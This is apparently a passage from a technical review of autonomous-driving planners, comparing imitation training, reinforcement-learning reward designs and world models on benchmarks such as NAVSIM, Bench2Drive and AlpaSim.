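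A team could settle much of the question of whether pretraining helps by training the same network twice on the same driving data, once starting from a pretrained VLM and once with the language layers starting from random values, and comparing the two on rare scenes in a closed-loop test. Until someone does, the case for a VLM is stronger for offline work, such as labeling driving clips, than for driving the car. Alpamayo 2 Super's labels scored 0.65 for similarity to experts' labels, against 0.45 for a general VLM of about the same size, and a person can check such labels before a smaller planner learns from them.

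## Training beyond imitation of human drivers

Almost every planner described so far, including Alpamayo-R1, learned to drive mainly by imitating recorded human trajectories. This causes faults that a larger network or a better trajectory generator does not remove. Developers can reduce these faults by controlling the network's inputs during imitation training or by adding a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), though the RL reward formula can also be wrong.

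### How imitation goes wrong

As the two-stage EPDMS shows, a planner trained on recordings copes badly once a small error has taken it off the human driver's path.

Other faults come from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in most training examples, so training does little to make the network use harder evidence. One such cue is the car's current speed, and KE:SAI calls reliance on it the copycat problem. This reliance leads to late braking, and at 12 m/s the car travels 6 m closer to where the vehicle ahead is braking in each half second of delay. An engineer can test for copying by replaying a scene in which the car ahead brakes and entering different speeds for the ego vehicle. If the plan continues at whatever speed the engineer enters, the planner is copying.

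Another shortcut is the target point, a marker on the planned route some way ahead of the car. Steering toward the marker is easier than interpreting the images, so the planner does so even when the marker is off the road. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) showed that this shortcut also helps models recover from steering errors. The marker is usually in the correct lane, so following it brings a drifting car back. This makes the shortcut hard to notice until a map error puts the marker off the road. A direct test is to move the marker 2 or 3 m sideways in recorded scenes and count how often the planned path leaves the road.

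*LEAD* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the gap between teacher and student. In CARLA, the teacher is an expert program that knows the whole route, while the student gets a single target point. With this gap and similar ones narrowed, the student planner TransFuser v6 reached a Driving Score of 95 on Bench2Drive, compared with 89.15 for SparseDriveV2. It also more than doubled the best earlier scores on two other CARLA benchmarks.

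### Three training stages in py123d_garage

In November 2026, KE:SAI released version 0.2 of py123d_garage, a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, together with its code, data and training recipe. The policy receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. The training data are all public and total about 1,800 hours, with about 1,650 from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes.

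The recipe withholds each shortcut until the network can manage without it:

1. In pretraining, the image network learns to detect objects and to segment a top-down view of the scene. It receives neither speed nor route.
2. Midtraining attaches the planner and supplies the speed but no target points, so at a fork the planner has to choose a branch from the scene alone.
3. Posttraining adds the target points and freezes the image network, so its features cannot deteriorate while the planner learns to follow a route.

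With the same compute budget, a planner that had target points from the start did worse.

Without target points, the network's inputs do not show which branch of a fork the recorded driver was about to take. KE:SAI therefore trains the planner by flow matching to keep it from averaging the branches.

During posttraining, KE:SAI drops each of the three target points with a probability of 91%. If the drops are independent, about 75% of samples have no points ($0.91^3 = 0.754$), 22% have one, 2% have two, and fewer than one in 1,000 have all three. In most samples the planner therefore has to drive from its images, and the points mainly help it at forks.

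Comparing the older image with the current one reveals motion, which a single image cannot show. A car that was 25 m ahead a second ago and is 20 m ahead now appears 25% wider in the newer image, so the network can detect that the gap is closing.

Training KE:SAI's policy takes less than a day on one machine with eight H100 chips. KE:SAI ran the same weights on six benchmarks and found that the policy performed on a par with the best published policy on each. The comparison includes only policies trained by imitation, without closed-loop fine-tuning or adjustment to the benchmark, which excludes many of the leaders. In Gao and colleagues' tests, KE:SAI's policy scored lower than DrivoR on PDMS but more than twice as high on AlpaSim and Odyssey.

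Alpamayo 1 has almost 150 times as many parameters as KE:SAI's policy, and NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving, about 44 times as many. NVIDIA released its weights but not its data or training recipe. KE:SAI's policy scores higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. The 7 hours of AlpaSim scenes in its training data may explain part of the lead, and the comparison excludes the larger Alpamayo 2 Super. Still, the result suggests that a good imitation recipe can make up for a large difference in model size and data.

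### Reward-weighted regression

Because similarity to a recording is a poor guide to safety, Zheng and colleagues added a stage of RL to Hyper Diffusion Planner, the planner they tested on public roads. For each recorded scene, the planner generates 32 trajectories, and a program checks them for collisions with the recorded motion of other road users. The network then trains on its own trajectories with a loss that gives more weight to good ones:

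$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta r}\,\lVert \hat v - v\rVert_P^2\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta = 1$ sets how much it counts, $v$ contains the velocities of a generated trajectory, $\hat v$ is the network's output, and $P$ is the matrix from the hybrid loss. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best possible network samples from the old distribution multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$. Guidance is meant to sample from the same kind of product at driving time, but reward-weighted regression builds the adjustment into the network's weights during training, so the car does not have to compute gradients.

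Suppose 24 of the 32 trajectories are safe, with a reward of 1, and 8 collide, with a reward of 0. Zheng and colleagues normalise the rewards by subtracting the group's mean (0.75) and dividing by its standard deviation (0.43), then exponentiate the results to get the weights. Safe trajectories have a normalised reward of 0.58 and a weight of $e^{0.58} = 1.78$, while colliding trajectories have a normalised reward of −1.73 and a weight of 0.18. Colliding trajectories then make up 3% of the weighted set instead of 25%.

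The method can only favour trajectories that the planner already generates. If all 32 trajectories collide, their rewards are equal and training skips the scene, even though the planner most needs correction there. The weights are also always positive, so training gives a colliding trajectory little weight but never pushes the planner away from it.

The reward considers only collisions. A collision that the ego vehicle causes carries a penalty of 1. A hit from behind carries only 0.3, because the recorded traffic cannot brake for a car that has slowed down. On the road, the success rate in safety-related situations improved, but the overall success rate rose only from 71.2% to 72.9% and the overall road score from 75.4 to 76.2. Differences this small could be due to chance. The stability score is 79.53 both before and after RL, so Zheng and colleagues may not have measured it again. A car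 that stops behind an obstacle and never moves again gets the full reward, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the reward made the car too cautious.

### Policy gradients through the denoising steps

A policy gradient can also push a planner away from bad trajectories, but it requires the probability of each one. A diffusion model cannot easily compute this for the finished trajectory, but it can for each denoising step. Zou and colleagues use this in DiffusionDriveV2. Each step draws a slightly cleaner trajectory $\tau_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution around the network's prediction $\mu$, so the log probability is $-\lVert\tau_{t-1}-\mu\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Training then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

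$$\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_{t-1}\mid\tau_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the step and $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the finished trajectory is than comparable ones. A positive advantage moves the predictions towards the steps taken, and a negative one moves them away. Every step gets the same advantage, although the loss discounts the early, noisy steps.

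DiffusionDrive's usual update adds no fresh noise, which would leave $\sigma$ at zero and the probability undefined. Zou and colleagues therefore add noise during training and omit it when driving. They draw one random factor for the forward direction and one for the sideways direction, and multiply all waypoints by them, because independent noise on every waypoint would make the path zigzag. A forward factor of 1.05 moves a waypoint at 24 m by 1.2 m and one at 4 m by 0.2 m, so the path stays smooth. In short training runs, the shared factors gave a PDMS of 90.1, compared with 89.7 for independent noise.

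The advantage comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developed for language models. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of samples from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group mixed all the anchors, the planner would learn to prefer the most common manoeuvre and lose the others. Zou and colleagues therefore compare only variants of the same anchor. This raised PDMS from 89.2 to 90.1 but has a side effect. The table uses invented rewards for two anchors at the crate in the middle of the street.

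| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage within its anchor | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the left | 0.95 | +1 | +1 |
| Passes on the left, more slowly | 0.85 | −1 | 0 |
| Goes straight, hits the crate gently | 0.30 | +1 | −1 |
| Goes straight, hits the crate at full speed | 0.10 | −1 | −1 |

When each trajectory is scored only against others from the same anchor, a gentle crash can receive a positive advantage and a safe but slower pass a negative one. Zou and colleagues correct this by setting negative advantages to zero and giving every collision an advantage of −1.

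DiffusionDriveV2 starts from DiffusionDrive's weights and keeps some imitation loss during training. Its PDMS was 91.2, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, with the same image network and two denoising steps. The ego progress subscore rose most, from 82.2 to 87.5, while the collision subscore barely changed (98.2 to 98.3). Zou and colleagues also built a larger network to choose among the candidate trajectories, so reinforcement learning does not account for the whole gain.

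### Separate rewards and ranked trajectories

A single score gives little information about what went wrong, since a PDMS of zero can mean that the car hit a pedestrian or that it put a wheel over the kerb. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *HAD* that one combined reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without better driving. Their planner picks a few plausible anchors and then refines variants of them. For each driving rule, a separate output learns which variants do best, and training normalises the rewards for each rule before adding them up.

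Computing rewards normally requires simulating every generated trajectory during training, which is slow. Yao and colleagues score a large fixed set of trajectories in advance and give each new trajectory the score of its nearest neighbour in that set. This can be wrong near a limit, because a trajectory that just touches the kerb may get the score of a neighbour that misses it. HAD scored a PDMS of 90.2, below DiffusionDriveV2, and an EPDMS of 88.6 on NAVSIM version 2. Its HD-Score of 30.8 on HUGSIM was 1.9 points above the best earlier planner in its comparison, a difference within the uncertainty of a single HUGSIM result.

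Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood to Utility*, build the score into the diffusion process itself. Their planner, QualiDrive, replaces noise levels with quality levels:

1. A program scores 262,144 trajectories in each of 103,288 training scenes, which gives about 27 billion labels.
2. For each scene and manoeuvre, it picks six variants of one path, ordered from poor to good.
3. The network learns to turn each variant into the next better one, given the current and the target quality level.
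4. When driving, it starts from poor trajectories and improves them in five steps. A second network then picks one of 512 results.

QualiDrive scored a PDMS of 94.5 and an EPDMS of 92.74 on navtest. The quality levels contributed little to this, since a version that learned only from the best trajectory of each set reached an EPDMS of 92.63. The ordered steps did raise the share of candidates with an EPDMS above 95 from 13% to 22%, so the final choice depends less on luck. QualiDrive leads the next planner, CLOVER, by 2.3 points of EPDMS. Extended comfort, which checks that successive plans agree, accounts for more than this lead. QualiDrive scored 98.2 on it against CLOVER's 75.5, and at a weight of 2/16 that difference is worth about 2.8 points.

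### Three rewards for Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* outputs a written reason as well as a trajectory, so NVIDIA rewards both. Several outputs for the same scene form a group, and the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta A_j}}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)\right], \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r .$$

Here $\tau_i$ is one output, $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and the KL term penalises the model for moving far from its pre-RL state. NVIDIA also calls this GRPO, but all its weights are positive, as in reward-weighted regression, so training reduces a bad output's influence without pushing the model away from it.

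The reward has three parts. The first is a grade from 0 to 5, which a large reasoning model gives the written reason by comparing it with the reference from the dataset. The second is the rule-based score for agreement between reason and trajectory. The third penalises distance from the human path, collisions and jerk.

RL is expensive, so NVIDIA selects the scenes in which the model's own preferences disagree most with the rewards and mixes in about as many random ones. It tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

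| Training | Error of the likeliest trajectory (m) | Grade for the reason | Reason and trajectory agree | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reason rewarded | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Agreement rewarded too | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| All three rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the stated reasons raised the trajectory error slightly. Most of the improvements are in quantities that NVIDIA also used as rewards, and the same kind of critic graded the reasons in both training and testing. The most informative change is therefore the fall in trajectory error from 2.19 to 1.92 m in the third row, where the reward did not include the trajectory. This suggests that making a model act on its stated reasons can improve its plans.

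### DriveZero and its simulated teacher

These planners all imitated human drivers before RL began. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, skips that step. RL needs a huge number of attempts, and rendering camera images for all of them would take too long, so DriveZero first trains a small teacher network, DriveRL, in a simulation without images. The teacher receives the true positions of other road users, the lane map and the state of the traffic lights. A camera-based student then learns from the teacher's trajectories.

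DriveRL has 5.7 million parameters and starts from random values. It trains for about 21 hours on 96 graphics chips, which run 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Each world starts from a recorded nuPlan scene. Other vehicles repeat their recorded motion or follow a distance-keeping rule, and now and then a car ahead brakes at up to 10 m/s², which rarely happens in the recordings. Five times a second, the teacher receives the reward

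$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big).$$

- $h_t$ is −1 for a collision and, depending on speed, around −2 for leaving the road.
- $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the run and otherwise 0.
- $g_t$ is a single payment of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 m of a goal point.
- The six factors $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

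A run has 110 steps, so perfect driving earns a total of 1 from the last term. Multiplying the factors prevents high values from masking a serious fault. If five factors are 1 and one is 0.1, the product is 0.1, whereas their average would be 0.85.

The table compares the teacher's nuPlan scores with those of a replay of the recorded human drive.

| Test set | Human, replayed traffic | DriveRL, replayed traffic | Human, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
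|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |

DriveRL scores higher than the human replay in every comparison, but the reactive columns overstate its lead because the simulated cars there depart from the recorded traffic and the replay cannot respond to them. The lead is 0.5 to 4 points in replayed traffic. The teacher also has perfect information about the scene, which no human driver has.

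Human driving still influences the training indirectly, because the scenes come from human drives and the teacher's training goals are positions that the human driver later reached. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) removes this influence. Its teacher learns by self-play, with the same network driving many cars at once. The simulator takes only maps from nuPlan, places the cars at random on lanes and sets goals 20 to 100 m ahead.

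DriveZero's student uses four cameras and outputs 64 candidate trajectories. Training adjusts only the candidate closest to the teacher's trajectory. A separate network learns to predict the components of the PDMS for each candidate, and the car follows the one with the highest predicted score. The student's image network learned to reproduce the features of four pretrained vision models, a step that needs no labelled driving images.

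| navtest | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveRL, true object positions | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with simulated scenes added | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The student beats the human driver only on progress. It collides, leaves the road and follows too closely more often than the human does, but the extra distance offsets this in the formula.

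Replacing human trajectories also has a smaller effect than the headline result suggests. In a controlled comparison, a student trained on human trajectories scored 93.9 and one trained on DriveRL's scored 93.6. Unlike a recording, the teacher can also show how to reach other goals from the same scene, such as turning left where the human went straight. Adding such examples raised the score to 94.4, which is 0.5 points above the student trained on human trajectories and less than the variation to expect between two training runs. All three students had the network that learns the PDMS components, which probably explains their high scores.

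The student imitates its teacher on recorded frames and never drives during training, so it can still drift off course. On navhard it scored 84.1 from the recorded positions and 60.8 from the shifted ones. With 237,000 simulated scenes from unusual positions added to its training data, it scored 82.3 from the recorded positions and 69.1 from the shifted ones, and its combined EPDMS rose from 51.5 to 57.1.

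A teacher with perfect information can also be hard to imitate. If it slows down for a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van, the student's images show no reason to brake. *LEAD* found that such differences between teacher and student limit driving performance in CARLA.

Xiaomi retrained DriveRL on its own logs with self-play, then ran it on a small fleet of cars. Separate detection and mapping modules supplied its inputs, so the cars ran the teacher, not the camera-based student. Xiaomi describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road but gives no success rates.

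### Reward gaming and over-cautious driving

RL improves what the reward measures, and behaviour that the reward omits can get worse unnoticed. Neither DriveRL's reward nor nuPlan's score has a term for red lights. *DriveZero* added a red-light term to the reward in a separate, smaller training run. The share of scenes in which the car ran a red light that the human had obeyed fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so choosing a model by nuPlan score would favour the one that ran more red lights. The reward also omits agreement between successive plans. On navhard's recorded positions, DriveRL scored 18.2 out of 100 for this agreement, compared with 51.6 for its student.

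A planner can also learn undesirable behaviour from odd weights in a scoring formula. PDMS penalises putting two wheels over the kerb more than hitting a crate, so a planner trained on it will favour the collision when those are its only options.

Over-caution is the opposite failure. None of the six quality factors in DriveRL's reward measures progress, so a car that stands still can earn almost all of the quality term and miss only the reward for reaching a goal. DriveRL still made adequate progress in at least 96% of scenes on every nuPlan test. Hyper Diffusion Planner's reward did not include progress at all. Over-caution is visible when collision figures improve while lane changes, merges or completed routes get worse, so a team should report both kinds of result together.

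The planners with the highest NAVSIM scores now train on the formula used to score them, either through a reward or through a network that learns its components. The test scenes differ from the training scenes and the formula contains real rules of driving, so a higher score can reflect better driving. Some of the benefit carries over to other tests. The version of DriveZero with simulated scenes scored 46.6 on HUGSIM without training on it, compared with 38.1 for a version of DrivoR that used the same simulated data. But a planner can also gain points by exploiting quirks in the formula, and a test that uses the same formula would not reveal this.

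The safest way to check whether RL has improved a planner's driving is to use a measure that played no part in training. For a planner trained on PDMS, that could be the red-light rate, the pass rate for turns, or a closed-loop simulator that its developers have not used. The comparison should include the same network trained by imitation alone. If RL raises PDMS but leaves the independent measure unchanged, the planner has probably learned to score higher on PDMS without driving much better.

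## Predicting future scenes with world models

DriveZero trains its teacher without camera images because rendering them is too slow. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, often given the ego vehicle's action. It can generate camera images of the predicted scene or make its prediction without generating images. It learns from ordinary driving recordings, which contain the images up to a given moment, the driver's next action and the images that followed.

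Developers use world models to generate rare scenes for training and testing, to improve a planner's features during training, and to compare candidate trajectories while the car is driving. Test scenes need realistic images but can be generated in a data centre, while a model that compares trajectories in the car must finish in well under a tenth of a second and doesn't need to generate images.

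### Pixels, a top-down grid or features

Suppose the ego vehicle continues at 8 m/s down the street with the parked van and the half-hidden pedestrian. A video model outputs the camera frames of the next few seconds, in which the van grows larger and the pedestrian may step out. A BEV model outputs a top-down grid of the areas that the van, cars and pedestrian will occupy. A feature model outputs only the vectors that an image network would compute from the future frames.

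Predicting video takes the most computation, much of it used on details such as shop fronts and leaves that do not affect the plan, but only video can serve as input when testing a camera-based planner. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid makes collisions easy to check but usually requires labelled training data. Features need no labels, but an engineer cannot tell by looking at them whether the predicted scene contains a pedestrian.

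### Video that follows the car's action

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* explains how a video model can stand in for the car's cameras. NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a general video diffusion model, and trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The planner, Alpamayo 1 in NVIDIA's set-up, outputs a trajectory.
2. AlpaSim moves the ego vehicle along it and draws a plain sketch of the new camera view, with lane lines, signs and a shaded box for each road user.
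3. OmniDreams starts from noise and denoises the next 8 frames. It uses the sketch, a text prompt that sets weather and light, and stored internal values from earlier frames, which keep the scene consistent.
4. The planner receives the frames and plans again.

The action affects the video only through the sketch. If the car steers left, the lane lines shift to the right in the sketch, and the video frames have to match it. OmniDreams generates 68 frames per second for one camera on a single GB300 chip, more than twice the recording rate. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports 4 frames per second for seven cameras on two chips.

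NVIDIA points out that a generated scene, unlike a simulator rebuilt from recordings, can continue through a right turn where the recorded car went straight. However, the traffic boxes in the sketch follow paths prepared in advance, for instance from a recording, so OmniDreams generates a pedestrian's appearance but not their path.

### Rare scenes from Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA

Some events are too rare for a fleet to record reliably. In its report on a Wayve model, the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International puts the US crash rate at about one per 535,000 miles and the share of crashes that involve a tree at 0.064%, which works out to one tree crash per 836 million miles. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. At the US rate, that distance would produce about a quarter of one tree crash on average.

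Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for interactive 3D environments. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, whereas Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to output lidar points as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene by specifying the car's driving actions, the layout of roads and road users, or a text prompt. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive with a different decision to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

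The British developer Wayve has taken the same approach with its GAIA series. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video for several cameras from the ego vehicle's motion, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout, in scenes from Britain, the US and Germany. Russell, Hu and colleagues trained it by flow matching on compressed video. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and ten times the pretraining data. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) lists the model's new test modes, which include altering a recorded scene to make it dangerous and showing the same scene through another vehicle's cameras.

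NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of general models that other developers can adapt. NVIDIA released the first ones openly in January 2025, after training them on millions of hours of driving and robotics video. According to NVIDIA, one branch, Cosmos Transfer, turns maps, depth images or lidar scans into realistic video, so a developer can produce many versions of one scene with different weather and lighting.

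Developers also train planners inside generated video. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, trained a planner this way and then ran it in real cars. With *openpilot 0.11*, the company shipped a driving model trained entirely in a learned simulator. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in generated scenes and reports that road testers noticed better driving, but gives no measurements from the road tests.

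### Whether generated tests match the road

Researchers often evaluate generated video with Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real clips. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions whether a better score means a better simulator. Waabi, a self-driving developer, instead defines a realistic simulator as one in which the driving system acts as it would on the road in the same situation. Stanford HAI concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

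The developers have published little evidence that simulated results match those on the road. Waymo's announcement does not compare the two. Wayve says that early studies show simulated tests closely match real driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the share of rejected synthetic tests fivefold, but James gives no figures for how closely they match. A government-funded project with the University of Warwick is now examining whether such models are valid for safety evaluation.

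*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests whether generated images change a planner's output. On recorded frames, plans made from the simulator's images were a median of 0.15 m from plans made from the originals at 4 s, and the decision to stop or go matched on 99.0% of frames. This is a good result, but at ten plans per second, a 20 s drive would include two mismatched decisions on average, and a single mismatch could change the outcome. The other road users follow their recorded paths, so the test does not evaluate simulated traffic behavior.

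The strongest published check of generated scenes against real driving is in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which tested six versions of a driving policy in both. The versions ranked in the same order, with a correlation of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The minus sign presumably means that a better simulated score went with fewer incidents on the road. With only six points, the true correlation behind the 0.88 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99 in magnitude. Xiaomi also made both the policies and the simulator. The result supports using generated scenes to choose between versions of one planner, but it does not show that crash rates in generated scenes equal those on the road, which a safety argument would need.

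### Predicting in features: AD-E2E-JEPA

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the features of a future image instead of the image itself. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a JEPA for driving that uses a single front camera. DINOv3, a frozen pretrained image network, turns each frame into a grid of vectors with 1,024 numbers each. A small projector then reduces the grid to a sixteenth as many vectors, with 256 numbers each, which is 64 times less data.

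A transformer takes the projected features $z$ of the past 2 s and an action $a_t$, the change in position and heading over the next half second. For a car holding 8 m/s on a straight road, the action is (4 m, 0 m, 0°). The network outputs the features $\hat z_{t+1}$ of the next frame, and training minimises

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda R .$$

The projector could bring the first term to zero by giving every image the same vector, which would make the features useless. The term $R$ prevents this collapse by projecting the features of many images onto random directions and penalising them if the resulting numbers do not follow a normal distribution, which identical vectors cannot produce.

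To test whether such features help an ordinary planner, Zhu and colleagues discarded the predictor, kept the image network and the projector, and added a simple trajectory decoder trained by imitation. This planner reached an EPDMS of 85.4 on navtest, compared with 80.2 for the same planner with a randomly initialized projector. The drivable-area subscore rose from 89.8 to 93.7 and extended comfort from 84.1 to 88.7.

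A 5-point gap is much larger than the usual variation between training runs. But the experiment has no version without a projector, so part of the gain may only recover what the compression lost. WA-JEPA, which uses several cameras and 64 A800 chips for pretraining, reaches 91.7. The largest version of AD-E2E-JEPA took four days on four A100 chips.

*Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests the same idea on a BEV planner, RFWorld. During training, an extra output predicts the positions of the road and road users at up to eight future moments, but the car never computes it while driving.

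| World-model layers | Trained to predict the future | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 88.9 |
| No | Yes | 89.4 |
| Yes | No | 88.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 90.5 |

The extra layers did not help without future labels. PDMS rose steadily with the number of labelled future moments, from 88.4 with none to 89.5 with two, 90.0 with four and 90.5 with eight, which is unlikely to be chance. On Bench2Drive, however, RFWorld has a Driving Score of 62.4, far below the 87.3 of UniTeD, which has no world model.

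### Why 0.8 seconds is too slow

AD-E2E-JEPA can also compare trajectories without a trained planner. It takes 256 typical trajectories and predicts the scene along each one in eight steps of half a second, feeding each prediction into the next step. It then picks the trajectory whose final predicted features are closest to those of a goal image.

The tests used the real camera image from 4 s later as the goal. A car on the road does not have this image, so the EPDMS of 67.3 measures the predictions rather than a usable planner. The score is 84.1 without the multipliers for collisions, leaving the road and similar faults, because distance to the goal does not penalise hitting something on the way.

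One plan takes 256 × 8 = 2,048 predictions, which an A100 data-centre chip finishes in 0.8 s. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which keep all the image vectors, need 92 and 101 s. A planner that runs ten times a second has 100 ms for everything, including perception. In 0.8 s, a car at 8 m/s covers 6.4 m, a quarter of the distance to the van, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.1 m, enough to step out from behind the van into the lane. Eight chips working in turn could produce ten plans per second, but each plan would still rely on images 0.8 s old.

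Trying fewer trajectories would not be enough to meet the deadline. The time is 1.4 s for 512 candidates, 2.5 s for 1,024 and 18.2 s for 8,192. These figures fit a fixed time of about 0.24 s plus 2.2 ms per candidate, so if the same relationship holds below 256 candidates, even one would take too long. Fewer candidates also make the choice coarser. The chosen trajectory ended 4.0 m from the human's position with 256 candidates and 2.8 m with 8,192.

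### Cheaper ways to compare candidates

WoTE, a 2025 planner, predicts a future bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid for each candidate trajectory. On an RTX 3090 desktop GPU, Wang and colleagues measured its latency at 37.0 ms for 256 candidates and 49.2 ms for 1,024. RFWorld computes one set of scene features for all candidates and looks up the features along each trajectory, which takes 37.5 ms for 1,024 candidates.

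However, because every candidate uses the same features, the predicted scene cannot depend on which one the car follows. In the merge described earlier, the model would predict the same behavior for the car behind whether the ego vehicle pulled in or waited. NAVSIM cannot reveal this weakness because its traffic is replayed.

*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) presents FastWorld, which predicts a separate future for each candidate trajectory but limits the computation this takes. It generates 64 trajectories, keeps the 16 most promising, and predicts a compact set of features for each, 1 s ahead, in a single step. A small network then uses these features to adjust each candidate's score. FastWorld reaches a PDMS of 92.2 and produces 132 plans per second on an RTX 4090. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) also re-ranks candidates by their predicted features.

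FastWorld's short horizon limits how useful its predictions are. At 8 m/s, the car takes about 3 s to reach a crate 25 m ahead, so the predicted features end long before any collision. Recordings also show only what happened after the action the driver took, so training can compare FastWorld's prediction with reality only for that action. For other candidate actions, the model learns only from simulator scores, so the predicted future may work as a learned score without being an accurate forecast.

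### Generating the scene and the action together

Some planners use one network, often called a world-action model, to output both the future scene and the trajectory. *ReDrive* (2026) jointly trains a video encoder, a predictor that turns four observed frames into the next four, and a diffusion network for the trajectory, so errors in either output adjust the shared features. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) combines world modelling with a VLA in one set of features, without generating future images. Jia and colleagues list the scores of several such models beside planners that use world models in other ways.

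| Planner | Use of the future scene | PDMS | Plans per second (chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Generates it explicitly | 86.2 | 0.4 (H20) |
| DriveLaW | Builds on a video generator | 89.1 | – |
| DriveVA | Builds on a video generator | 90.9 | – |
| DriveWorld-VLA | Shares features between scene and plan | 91.3 | 1.2 (H20) |
| Drive-JEPA | Pretrains the image network on video | 93.7 | 18 (RTX 4090) |
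| FastWorld | Scores 16 candidates | 92.2 | 132 (RTX 4090) |

The chips differ, but that does not explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Generating the scene does not lead to a higher score either. DrivoR, which has no world model, also has a PDMS of 93.7, and DriveZero has 94.8.

NVIDIA reports a more favourable result in simulated driving, where a planner of about 2 billion parameters built from OmniDreams collided in 4.2% of drives, compared with 6.9% for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. Most of the drop came from rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%, while frontal collisions fell only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Replayed traffic can run into a car just because it sets off late, so the new planner may be safer or may only keep closer to the human driver's timing.

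### Wrong physics, ignored actions and growing errors

A generated scene can look realistic and still break the laws of motion. Ordinary recordings contain few crashes, so they provide little evidence of what a crash does to a car. Xiaomi adds crashes and swerves from simulators to its training data, including CARLA drives in which it disturbs the ego vehicle or a car beside it. It also adds clips from another video generator, made with prompts checked for plausible reaction times and braking distances. Xiaomi reviews these clips by hand because they can pass on the other generator's mistakes.

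An engineer can check whether a world model's scenes are physically realistic by measuring the motion in them. A car at 14 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s², near the limit on dry tarmac, needs about 12 m to stop. If a generated car stops in 5 m, it has braked at almost 20 m/s², and a planner that passes a test in such a scene may have learned to follow too closely.

The second failure is a world model whose predictions don't depend on the action. Human drivers respond sensibly to what is in front of them, so past images are usually enough to predict what the driver will do, and a network can predict the next frame without using the action. If the input action were to drive straight at the crate, such a model would still generate frames of the car swerving, and a bad planner would pass the test. The world model in *See Tomorrow, Act Today* (2026) generates eight future frames from the current image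 alone, so the frames cannot show how the consequences of candidate actions differ.

Zhu and colleagues use a hit rate to test whether a world model ignores the vehicle's action. The model predicts a future for each of 256 candidate trajectories, and the hit rate is the share of scenes in which the recorded trajectory leads to the predicted future closest to the real one. A model that ignored the action would predict the same future for every candidate, so its hit rate would be about 0.4%. AD-E2E-JEPA reached 53.8%. LeWM, a faster model that describes each image with a single vector, reached 5.7%, so its predictions barely distinguished the candidates.

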